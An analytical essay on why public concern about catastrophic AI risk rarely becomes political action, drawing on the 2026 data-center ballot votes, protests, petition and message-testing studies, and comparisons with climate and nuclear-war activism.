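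Pollsters could also check the survival question by asking a separate group the same question about a rarely discussed danger, such as a supervolcano. If 70% were concerned that a supervolcano could potentially threaten human survival, most of the 73% for AI could reflect the question's wording rather than concern about AI in particular. If only 30% were, the wording couldn't be the main reason for AI's result.

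## What people worried about AI have done, and what experiments have moved

Americans have voted heavily against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Protests against AI development itself have drawn far fewer people. In the one trial described here that offered people a real petition about AI, most of those who said they would sign it never did.

### The data-center votes of November 2026

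On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won all but one. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026) gives the same total for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Lundry (2026) counted 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*. The totals differ at least partly because Lundry found seven proposals for temporary halts on the ballot in Maine, while Bonatesta found three.

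By Lundry's count, people cast about 260,000 votes on these measures, 73% of them for restriction. More than 100 million Americans vote in a midterm election, so at most about three in a thousand midterm voters took part. Nine of the 40 wins on Bonatesta's list have no legal force.

The next table gives Lundry's averages for each type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
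|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rules for large projects or zoning | 5 | 51% |
| Financial condition for tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. The ballot wording didn't mention data centers, so some voters who oppose them may not have realized what the vote was about.

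These results are close to what people tell pollsters. In exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, but Washington State's second carbon measure lost after leading in a poll. One likely reason for the difference is that a carbon price would have raised voters' own bills, whereas many voters expect their bills to rise if a data center is built. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists jobs, investment and property tax revenue among the benefits of data centers. Blocking one means giving up such benefits, but voters are not billed for jobs that are never created.

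The towns weren't a random sample, either. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many of these towns already had organized opponents.

In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents who opposed the plan collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. Most of these voters just had to mark a few more boxes on a ballot they were already filling in. They could do so only because a few neighbors had spent their evenings collecting signatures, which, by Olson's argument, those neighbors had little reason to do.

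A single vote is also more likely to change the result in a small place. Sprigg Township, Ohio, voted to adopt zoning, its only way to get a say over a planned data center. The measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots, a margin of roughly 40 votes. A resident there had a far better chance of affecting the result than Ruth, whose evening has a one-in-a-million chance.

It is less clear whether data centers changed votes for candidates. In late October, the data firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in a poll that OpenAI paid for. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The NBC exit poll, in which 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor, may have exaggerated their influence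 in the same way. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the incumbent "the face of data centers". But Democrats made gains across the country that day, so Brown might have won anyway.

### What opponents of data centers object to

Catastrophic AI risk seems to have had little to do with these votes. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Supporters of a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, said it would protect air, drinking water, health and utility rates. The ban passed 10,321 to 1,362, according to the official count in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

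Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes a survey in which opponents gave reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, 16% mentioned pollution, and about one in five mentioned bills or other costs. The writer Andy Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI itself. The range is wide because some people may fall into two categories. Masley worries about dangerous AI and would have liked the backlash to be about that, but concludes it is mostly about water, power and land.

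Other surveys suggest a larger role for AI. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a poll of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, in which views of data centers were closely tied to unease about AI, the power of technology companies and who will share in the profits. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports Pew's finding that living near a data center has little effect on what people think of them. If noise and water shortages were the main cause of opposition, people living nearby would probably object more than others.

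*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* makes a similar argument from the fact that data centers are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more damage to people's health. But voters act on the harm they expect, which may be much larger than the real harm. Masley blames years of alarming news stories about water and electricity, which would have reached people whether or not they lived near a data center. Distrust of AI companies could still matter, because people who dislike a company more readily believe the worst about its data centers.

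Here, too, AI looks more important when pollsters list it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* gave people a list of possible influences on their opinion, including AI development, and a large majority said five or more had mattered. In Gallup's survey, which had no list, at least 73% of data center opponents didn't mention AI. Even those who did may have meant jobs or fake videos, so the share who opposed a data center out of fear of catastrophe is probably well below 27%.

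This matters to anyone who hopes to recruit these voters for AI safety. A person who objects to a data center's water use can be satisfied if the company recycles its water or builds in the next county, but neither change makes advanced AI safer.

### Protests, public comments and boycotts

Opponents of data centers have also held protests. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) covers a national day of protest on July 18, which the group HumansFirst coordinated. A former leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement of 2009, co-founded the group. Some of the 142 protests may have been tiny, since the figure doesn't measure attendance. For comparison, ACLED, an independent organization that records protests and political violence, counted 789 US demonstrations on all subjects in its monthly report for May (*United States and Canada Overview*, 2026).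 It also found that data centers were causing a sharp rise in demonstrations.

People have also complained directly to officials. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. Speaking at a council meeting takes more effort than answering a poll. But residents who don't mind a data center have little reason to attend, so the 90% doesn't measure opinion among all residents.

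Protests against AI development itself have been smaller. A local television reporter found about two dozen people at a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

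The largest of these crowds gathered in London in November for a march held by the British branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language news report, put the crowd at hundreds and quoted a marcher who feared an "existential risk". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put PauseAI's rally that weekend at around 1,000. Even the higher figure is only about one person for every 9,000 Londoners. But most Londoners probably never heard about the march, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many of them care.

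Hundreds more marched in London on December 5, this time with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They called for AI regulation and an end to data center expansion, so some may not have been worried about extinction from AI.

Boycotts of AI services are harder to measure than marches. Only the company knows how many customers leave, and a customer may leave because a rival is cheaper. A campaign can count pledges, but someone who pledges to boycott a chatbot may never have paid for it. Petitions and mass emails to legislators are also hard to measure, because the totals usually come from the organizers, who benefit from large numbers and may count the same person more than once.

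### A trial with a real petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Instead of relying on organizers, the researchers put their own three petitions about AI and automation on the website Change.org. An optimistic petition asked politicians to promote the technology, a pessimistic one asked them to protect workers from it, and a balanced one asked for both.

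Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions. Minutes later, at the end of the survey, they could follow a link to the petition they had chosen, and around 3% of all participants signed. If everyone who signed had said they would, about one in 14 of the people who said they would sign did.

That is a much larger drop than in the George Mason surveys on climate, where the number of people who had signed a petition was nearly a third of the number willing to sign one. Part of the drop may be because participants had to leave the survey and sign on a public website, whereas people in the climate megastudy could write their letters on the spot. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company didn't allow it.

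They calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. But someone would have to show the petition to every American, and people who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to click on things.

Before answering the question about petitions, most participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. In the control group, which read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

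| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | -2.6 | -3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | -3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear effect |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its result. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what a worried campaigner would write, didn't clearly reduce willingness to sign. The balanced statement did, but almost all of the drop was in willingness to sign the optimistic petition, so a campaign to protect workers from AI would have lost little support. The drop came mainly from people with no clear opinion beforehand, so hearing about AI's uncertain effects may have made them less sure what to ask for.

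The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to sign anything themselves. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that none of the statements still affected their policy preferences.

This is only weak evidence that information about AI lowers political participation. The statements were political arguments, and Battiston and colleagues couldn't link signatures on Change.org to the statement each signer had read. The drops of 3 and 3.5 points therefore reflect what people said they would do, which was a poor guide to what they did in the trial. The trial was also about jobs and wages, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a petition about human extinction.

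### Jobs and children against extinction

People who want the public to press for AI safety disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (which includes extinction).

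Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give everything high marks. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth of six.

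The method ranks messages against one another and can't show whether any of them would get people to act. If a message about jobs would lead 30 readers in 1,000 to write to their representative, and a message about extinction would lead 29, the jobs message could win. It could win just as clearly if the numbers were 30 and 0, or 2 and 1. One message has to rank last even if they all work, or if none does. The climate contest by Sinclair and colleagues at least asked people what they intended to do.

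Trippenbach and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than style, but a better writer might still have produced a better line about extinction.

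Trippenbach and Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, and a third author works for the communications agency Blue State. They take the possibility of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unimportant. But the results support the strategy they recommend.

They say talk of extinction might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Searching takes little effort, but people did it without a pollster prompting them.

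Nuclear war is an awkward case for this argument, since few subjects involve more death, and the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped make preventing it a public cause. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it means a reminder of death need not put people off if they can picture the danger.

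### The case for talking about extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, takes the opposite approach. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about it at Harvard, then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

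About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

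The people who knew least about the subject changed the most.

| Had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

None of the newcomers lowered their estimates, which is evidence against the idea that people instinctively reject any mention of their own death. But there were only 15 newcomers, and all had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

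The study also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The study did not measure whether participants did anything afterward or still held the same view a week later. In the trial with real petitions, even a statement that changed people's policy views had no measurable effect after two months.

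The message test and the Harvard study are compatible. An hour of argument may persuade someone willing to listen, even if a single line about extinction may sound absurd to someone scrolling through a survey. Campaigners who need to reach millions of people can't give each one an hour, but public talks might work well for those who want a few thousand committed volunteers.

The two approaches also differ in what they lead people to support. Someone who writes to a representative because AI threatens her job may be content with retraining or unemployment pay, which wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous system. People who write out of fear of extinction are more likely to ask for limits on the most advanced AI. A message about jobs could therefore produce twice as many letters and still do less to reduce catastrophic risk.

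In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign people to messages about jobs, children or extinction, let them write to a representative, and count the letters that reached the office. They would also need to read the letters to see what people asked for.

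## Which climate findings carry over to AI

A climate finding carries over to AI if the conditions that made it work also exist for AI. Opower's letters to households, comparing their electricity use with that of similar homes nearby, cut use because every home had a meter, the comparison was fair, and people could immediately turn off a light. No meter measures a person's contribution to catastrophic AI risk, so a similar campaign would have no individual figures to compare.

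This test depends on how well researchers can explain the original result. They understand fairly well why households stay on a green default, but they know much less about why the quiz on collective efficacy did so well in the climate megastudy, so it is harder to say whether a version about AI would work. Findings about how people answer surveys should carry over most easily, because they depend little on the survey's topic.

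### Writing to a legislator about AI

Suppose Ruth is as worried about AI as she is about the climate, and is considering writing to her member of parliament. She thinks a letter has a 10% chance of making the politician take AI more seriously, an outcome she values at 3, the top of the scale. She is 95% sure that writing it will take half an evening, which she values at -1. Her attitude toward writing is therefore (0.1 × 3) + (0.95 × -1), or -0.65, even though she is very worried.

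The table applies the theory of planned behavior, with the same invented weights as for her electricity tariff. It compares her present intention with her intention after each of two changes. In the first, she comes to think the letter has a 50% chance of working. In the second, her union asks members to write and sends them a draft.

| | Weight | Now | More faith in letters | Union asks and sends a draft |
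|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward writing | 0.4 | -0.65 | 0.55 | -0.65 |
| Social norm | 0.2 | -1.0 | -1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perceived behavioral control | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Intention (weighted sum) | | -0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

More worry wouldn't help in any column, because Ruth already values the outcome as highly as the scale allows.

American polls also suggest that a lack of concern isn't what limits action on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in 10 say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

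Control is more doubtful. Anyone can find a legislator's address, but it is harder to know what to ask for, and a legislator can't vote on "regulate AI strictly." People may also feel more capable than they are. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 American adults surveyed in summer 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average. A letter writer doesn't need to pass that test, but someone who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one may well put off writing.

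The social norm is probably the weakest of the factors that turn concern into action, particularly because nobody has asked people to act. Not having been asked was the most common reason American voters gave for not contacting officials about global warming, and when the megastudy's control group was asked to write, 41% did. An organization that asks people to write about AI can also tell them what to request, which strengthens their sense of control.

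Belief that letters work may be nearly as weak, but there is little evidence on whether they do, because the climate researchers didn't track what their letters achieved. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That is encouraging for organized campaigns, but it doesn't show what one more letter adds, and the count leaves out groups that failed.

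### One driver and one subscriber

Individuals seem able to do less about AI than about the climate. This is true in private life, though the difference isn't mainly one of size.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026. The United States produces 13% of the world total, according to *Global carbon budget* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The average American therefore accounts for about 14 tonnes, or one part in 2.7 billion of the world's fossil emissions.

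If a subscriber pays $20 a month to an AI company that takes in $50 billion a year, her $240 a year is about one part in 208 million of its revenue, roughly 13 times the American's share of global emissions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because her share is of one company's revenue while the American's is of the whole world's emissions. If all AI companies together took in $200 billion a year, her share of the total would still be about three times the American's.

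But a share matters only if reducing it reduces the harm, as it does for carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of it warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A driver who gives up a car that emits 4 tonnes a year therefore prevents about two trillionths of a degree of warming each year. That is a tiny amount, but a million drivers would prevent a million times as much.

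Scientists can estimate how many more tonnes of CO2 the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature, but nobody can calculate how much revenue AI companies can earn before the chance of a catastrophe reaches 5%. LMU's *Global CO2 emissions reach record high in 2025* reports that the world could keep emitting at the 2025 rate for only about four more years and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

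Nobody knows whether the lost $240 raises or lowers risk, either. It might slow the company down by leaving it slightly less to spend on computer chips, or investors might make up the difference. The subscriber might move to a rival that takes fewer precautions, or the company might save money by cutting safety research. If serving her cost the company more than $20 a month, her departure would improve its finances.

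Private climate action still has little effect compared with other forces. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% this year, mainly because of growth in solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran. That is about 150 million tonnes, as much as nearly 40 million drivers would save by giving up their cars for a year. Concerned drivers at least know what they can do and how small the effect would be, while concerned AI users know neither.

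Individuals may be able to do more about AI through politics than they can about the climate. A law to cut emissions has to change how hundreds of millions of people heat their homes and travel, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. However, those companies aren't all in one country. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and Americans can't control what China does by writing to their legislators.

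### Careers and whistleblowing

A few people have much larger shares. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company with 5,000 employees withholds one part in 5,000 of its staff, about 40,000 times the subscriber's share of revenue. But the company will probably hire someone else, so the engineer's effect is only the difference between the two. That difference could be large for one of the few people able to lead a difficult project, and close to zero for most applicants. A worried engineer may also be more useful inside the company than the person who would take the job instead.

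Replacement is less of a problem for whistleblowers. If an employee reveals that their company hid the results of a dangerous test, the public learns something that perhaps only a handful of people could have disclosed. The employee may lose their career and face a lawsuit.

Neither option helps Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. They may matter a great deal for the risk itself, but they can do little to close the gap between public concern and public action.

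### Six findings

The table applies the test to six climate findings. "Conditional" means the finding should carry over only to some people or situations, or that it depends on something nobody has measured.

| Climate finding | What made it hold | Is that present for AI? | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions overstate action | Saying yes is free and acting takes effort | Yes | Likely |
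| People do cheap acts first | Some acts cost much more than others | Yes | Likely |
| Defaults and feedback change household behavior | A supplier can set the default, a meter shows the result, and households have something harmful to cut | Mostly not | Unlikely |
| If-then plans help people act | People mean to act but forget or put it off | Only for those who already intend to act | Conditional |
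| Messages about collective efficacy increase advocacy | People can believe that campaigns succeed | Partly | Conditional |
| Correcting misjudged support increases action | People underestimate how many others care | Unknown | Conditional |

There is already direct evidence that intentions overstate action on AI. Only about one in 14 of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. Promises of sacrifice are even less reliable. In the climate megastudy, Goldwert and colleagues found that 79% of the control group said they were likely to commit to flying less and 71% to eating less beef. A poll in which most people said they would give up chatbots for safety would be similarly weak evidence that they would do it.

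The rule that people take the easiest actions first is less discouraging for AI than for the climate. Turning off a light is easy but saves little carbon, while a few hundred votes, which are also easy to cast, can stop a data center. The benefit of a public act doesn't depend on how hard it is for the person, so campaigners can look for acts that are both easy and useful. Climate campaigners can do the same by asking for votes instead of shorter showers.

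The findings on household defaults and feedback do not carry over to AI because AI users have no known equivalent of wasted electricity. A chatbot company could stop training its models on customers' conversations unless they opted in. Most customers would probably keep that default, but the company might train on other data instead. An app could tell users that they use AI more than their neighbors do, but even if they then used it less, it would be unclear whether this made anyone safer.

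Defaults might still work for public action. A union could put a pound of each member's monthly dues toward a campaign for AI regulation unless the member objected. Many would pay, including some who had never thought about AI, so the money would be poor evidence that members were concerned about it.

If-then plans could help someone who already intends to go to a public meeting next month. They probably would have made little difference in the petition trial, because few people could have forgotten the petition within minutes of saying they would sign it.

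Messages about collective efficacy need an example of success that people can believe in. The climate quiz could point to the Sunrise Movement's part in getting climate policies into law. A campaign on AI could point to the data-center votes, but those were mostly about water, power and land. Goldwert and colleagues also found that a message combining efficacy with threat and injustice did less well than the one combining efficacy with happiness and friendship. A campaign about extinction can hardly avoid talking about the threat, though its local meetings could still be friendly and enjoyable.

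Nobody seems to have measured how people judge other people's worry about AI, so it is unclear whether they underestimate it, as they do with climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 80% to 90% of Americans underestimate how many others are concerned about the climate and support major climate policies. When Andre and colleagues corrected people's beliefs about what others do and think, people became more willing to act.

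People tend to underestimate how concerned others are about climate change, but the closest evidence on AI suggests the opposite pattern. Across the four studies in *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which had 1,070 participants in total, people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it. If people also overestimate how worried others are, publishing the true level of worry could weaken concern instead of prompting action.

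That doesn't necessarily follow, because people can both like AI and fear it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. A pollster could settle the question cheaply by asking people whether AI could threaten human survival, and then what percentage of others they think said yes. Campaigners would have good reason to publicize Quinnipiac's 73% if the average guess was 40%, but not if it was 80%.

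### Where the two cases differ

Climate change has been visible for decades. CSIRO expects the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to rise by 2.2 parts per million in 2026, and people can see floods and feel heat waves. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable measure, and a society can't learn from a catastrophe that it doesn't survive. The German households that had suffered flood damage were more ready to carry out their plans, so the lack of similar experience with AI makes action less likely. But visibility hasn't made climate change very salient either, since only 1% of Americans name it or the environment as the country's most important problem.

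Experts agree far more about the causes of climate change than about whether AI could end human life. Their disagreement about AI makes action harder, because anyone who prefers to do nothing can find an expert who isn't worried. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry.

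That figure measures something closer to salience than to concern. A researcher can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. No topic dominated the answers, and malicious use, one of the most common, got only 11%. Leaders of companies at the forefront of AI have a great deal to lose from regulation, but Ortutay and Sanders report that some have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

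AI divides the parties less than climate does, which should help campaigners. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, so a campaigner can ask for it in either party's districts. But voters concerned about AI can't act on that concern by choosing a party, as climate voters can. The party division could also grow, since views of AI have changed quickly. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did.

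Many people benefit from AI every day. In the same survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool and 27% used one daily, while 31% of employed people said their job required it. These benefits make boycotts harder, but the climate case is similar, because people also enjoy their cars and warm houses. The benefits of AI should be a smaller obstacle to public action, because a limit on the most advanced future systems would leave today's chatbots running. Users would lose only improvements they haven't had yet, whereas drivers pay fuel taxes immediately.

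AI also changes much faster than the climate does. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Opower needed about two years of letters to produce lasting energy savings, and a movement that takes that long to form could end up campaigning against systems that companies have already replaced.

A fast pace helps campaigners because new incidents keep bringing the subject back into the news. It also makes timing important. In the petition trial, the statements about AI had no measurable effect on policy preferences about two months later, so a message may be most effective just before a vote or legislative decision. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger about unfairness predicts protest, but the survey summary doesn't include the reasons for people's anger.

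### The check against nuclear war

If people do little about AI because they have few ways to address it on their own and doubt that public action works, they should have responded similarly to the threat of nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people, mostly Americans, had responded to that threat since 1945.

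On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three. In a national poll, about 70% thought their own chances of surviving one were poor. Combining the two, Fiske calculates that people in effect gave themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom thought about it, and they reported fear and worry mainly when researchers asked. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. Most took no action, such as writing to their representatives, joining or funding antinuclear groups, or signing petitions.

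This is dormant concern, and it closely resembles the present pattern for AI. It also makes explanations based on what is peculiar to AI less convincing, because nuclear weapons were already a familiar danger in the 1980s and people did not depend on them at work.

Antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens acting together could help prevent it. Their attitudes were only somewhat stronger than average. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) draws the same contrast. This fits the climate surveys, in which concern differed little between people who acted and people who didn't. Most of the evidence is correlational, though, and someone who joins an antinuclear group will naturally think about nuclear war more.

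Fiske doesn't consider the inactive majority irrational. A disaster can be enormous and still be beyond one person's influence, which is Olson's argument applied to war. Fiske adds that nobody really knew whether citizens' action would help prevent a nuclear war.

The nuclear freeze was a simple demand with overwhelming support, yet most of its supporters didn't write letters. This counts against the hope that many people would write about AI if they knew what to request. A clear proposal on AI would probably also need somebody to ask people, one by one, to act on it.

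### Salience and *The Day After*

Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick studied the salience of nuclear war in a 1986 article on open survey questions, which let people answer in their own words. Krosnick later worked on a similar problem for the climate with Yeager and Larson. They found that people rarely mentioned global warming or the environment when asked the standard question about the most important problem. But when they asked other people which problem would be the world's most serious one in the future if nobody acted to stop it, more people named global warming or the environment than anything else.

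Pollsters should ask the same question about the future before concluding from Gallup's 1% that few people care about AI. Even if the answers showed more concern, the public wouldn't necessarily be about to act. Fiske's evidence that nuclear war had low salience included people's reports that they seldom thought about it. A survey could ask how often people think about an AI catastrophe, which would help show how much attention the 73% pay to the issue.

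The television film *The Day After* also seems to have achieved less than campaigners now believe. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised an issue's salience and mobilized the public. Fiske agrees that salience rose, but reports that the increase faded within several weeks and also occurred among people who hadn't watched, apparently because of the publicity around the film. Repeated studies found no effect on people's policy preferences, and the White House and Congress received no flood of mail. Some viewers did call an antinuclear telephone line or contact campaign groups, mainly for information. The film might still have influenced politicians or existing activists, whom surveys of ordinary viewers would miss.

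Those calls suggest that a film or an alarming incident may, for a few weeks, make people look for something to do, and that a group with a request ready could recruit some of them. Fiske likewise recommends giving frightened people an action they can carry out and believe will work. This doesn't contradict the climate megastudy, because a frightening message that includes such an action may work better than one that doesn't, even if a cheerful message works better than both.

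Fiske explains that salience strengthens whatever response a person already tends to have, so more attention to an issue doesn't always help the same side. More attention to AI should help people who want more caution, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly, though the 8% may include people with much more money and influence.

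### Private remedies and long lulls

People could prepare for nuclear war on their own by building a shelter or storing food. The survivalists who did this thought nuclear war was likely but didn't report being worried. They believed that a person could survive it and that nobody could prevent it, so they had little faith in politics. Antinuclear activists believed that it could be prevented but not survived. People are split in a similar but milder way over AI. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining may be sensible, but people who treat AI as a private problem have little reason to write to a legislator.

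Concern about nuclear war rose and fell during the Cold War. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes a decline in public engagement between 1963 and 1980. The danger remained, and Boyer quotes the diplomat George Kennan's complaint in 1981 that "we have gone on piling weapon upon weapon". By the time Fiske wrote, worldwide concern was higher than ever. So public concern can lie dormant for 17 years and then return, but AI technology would change a great deal during a lull that long.
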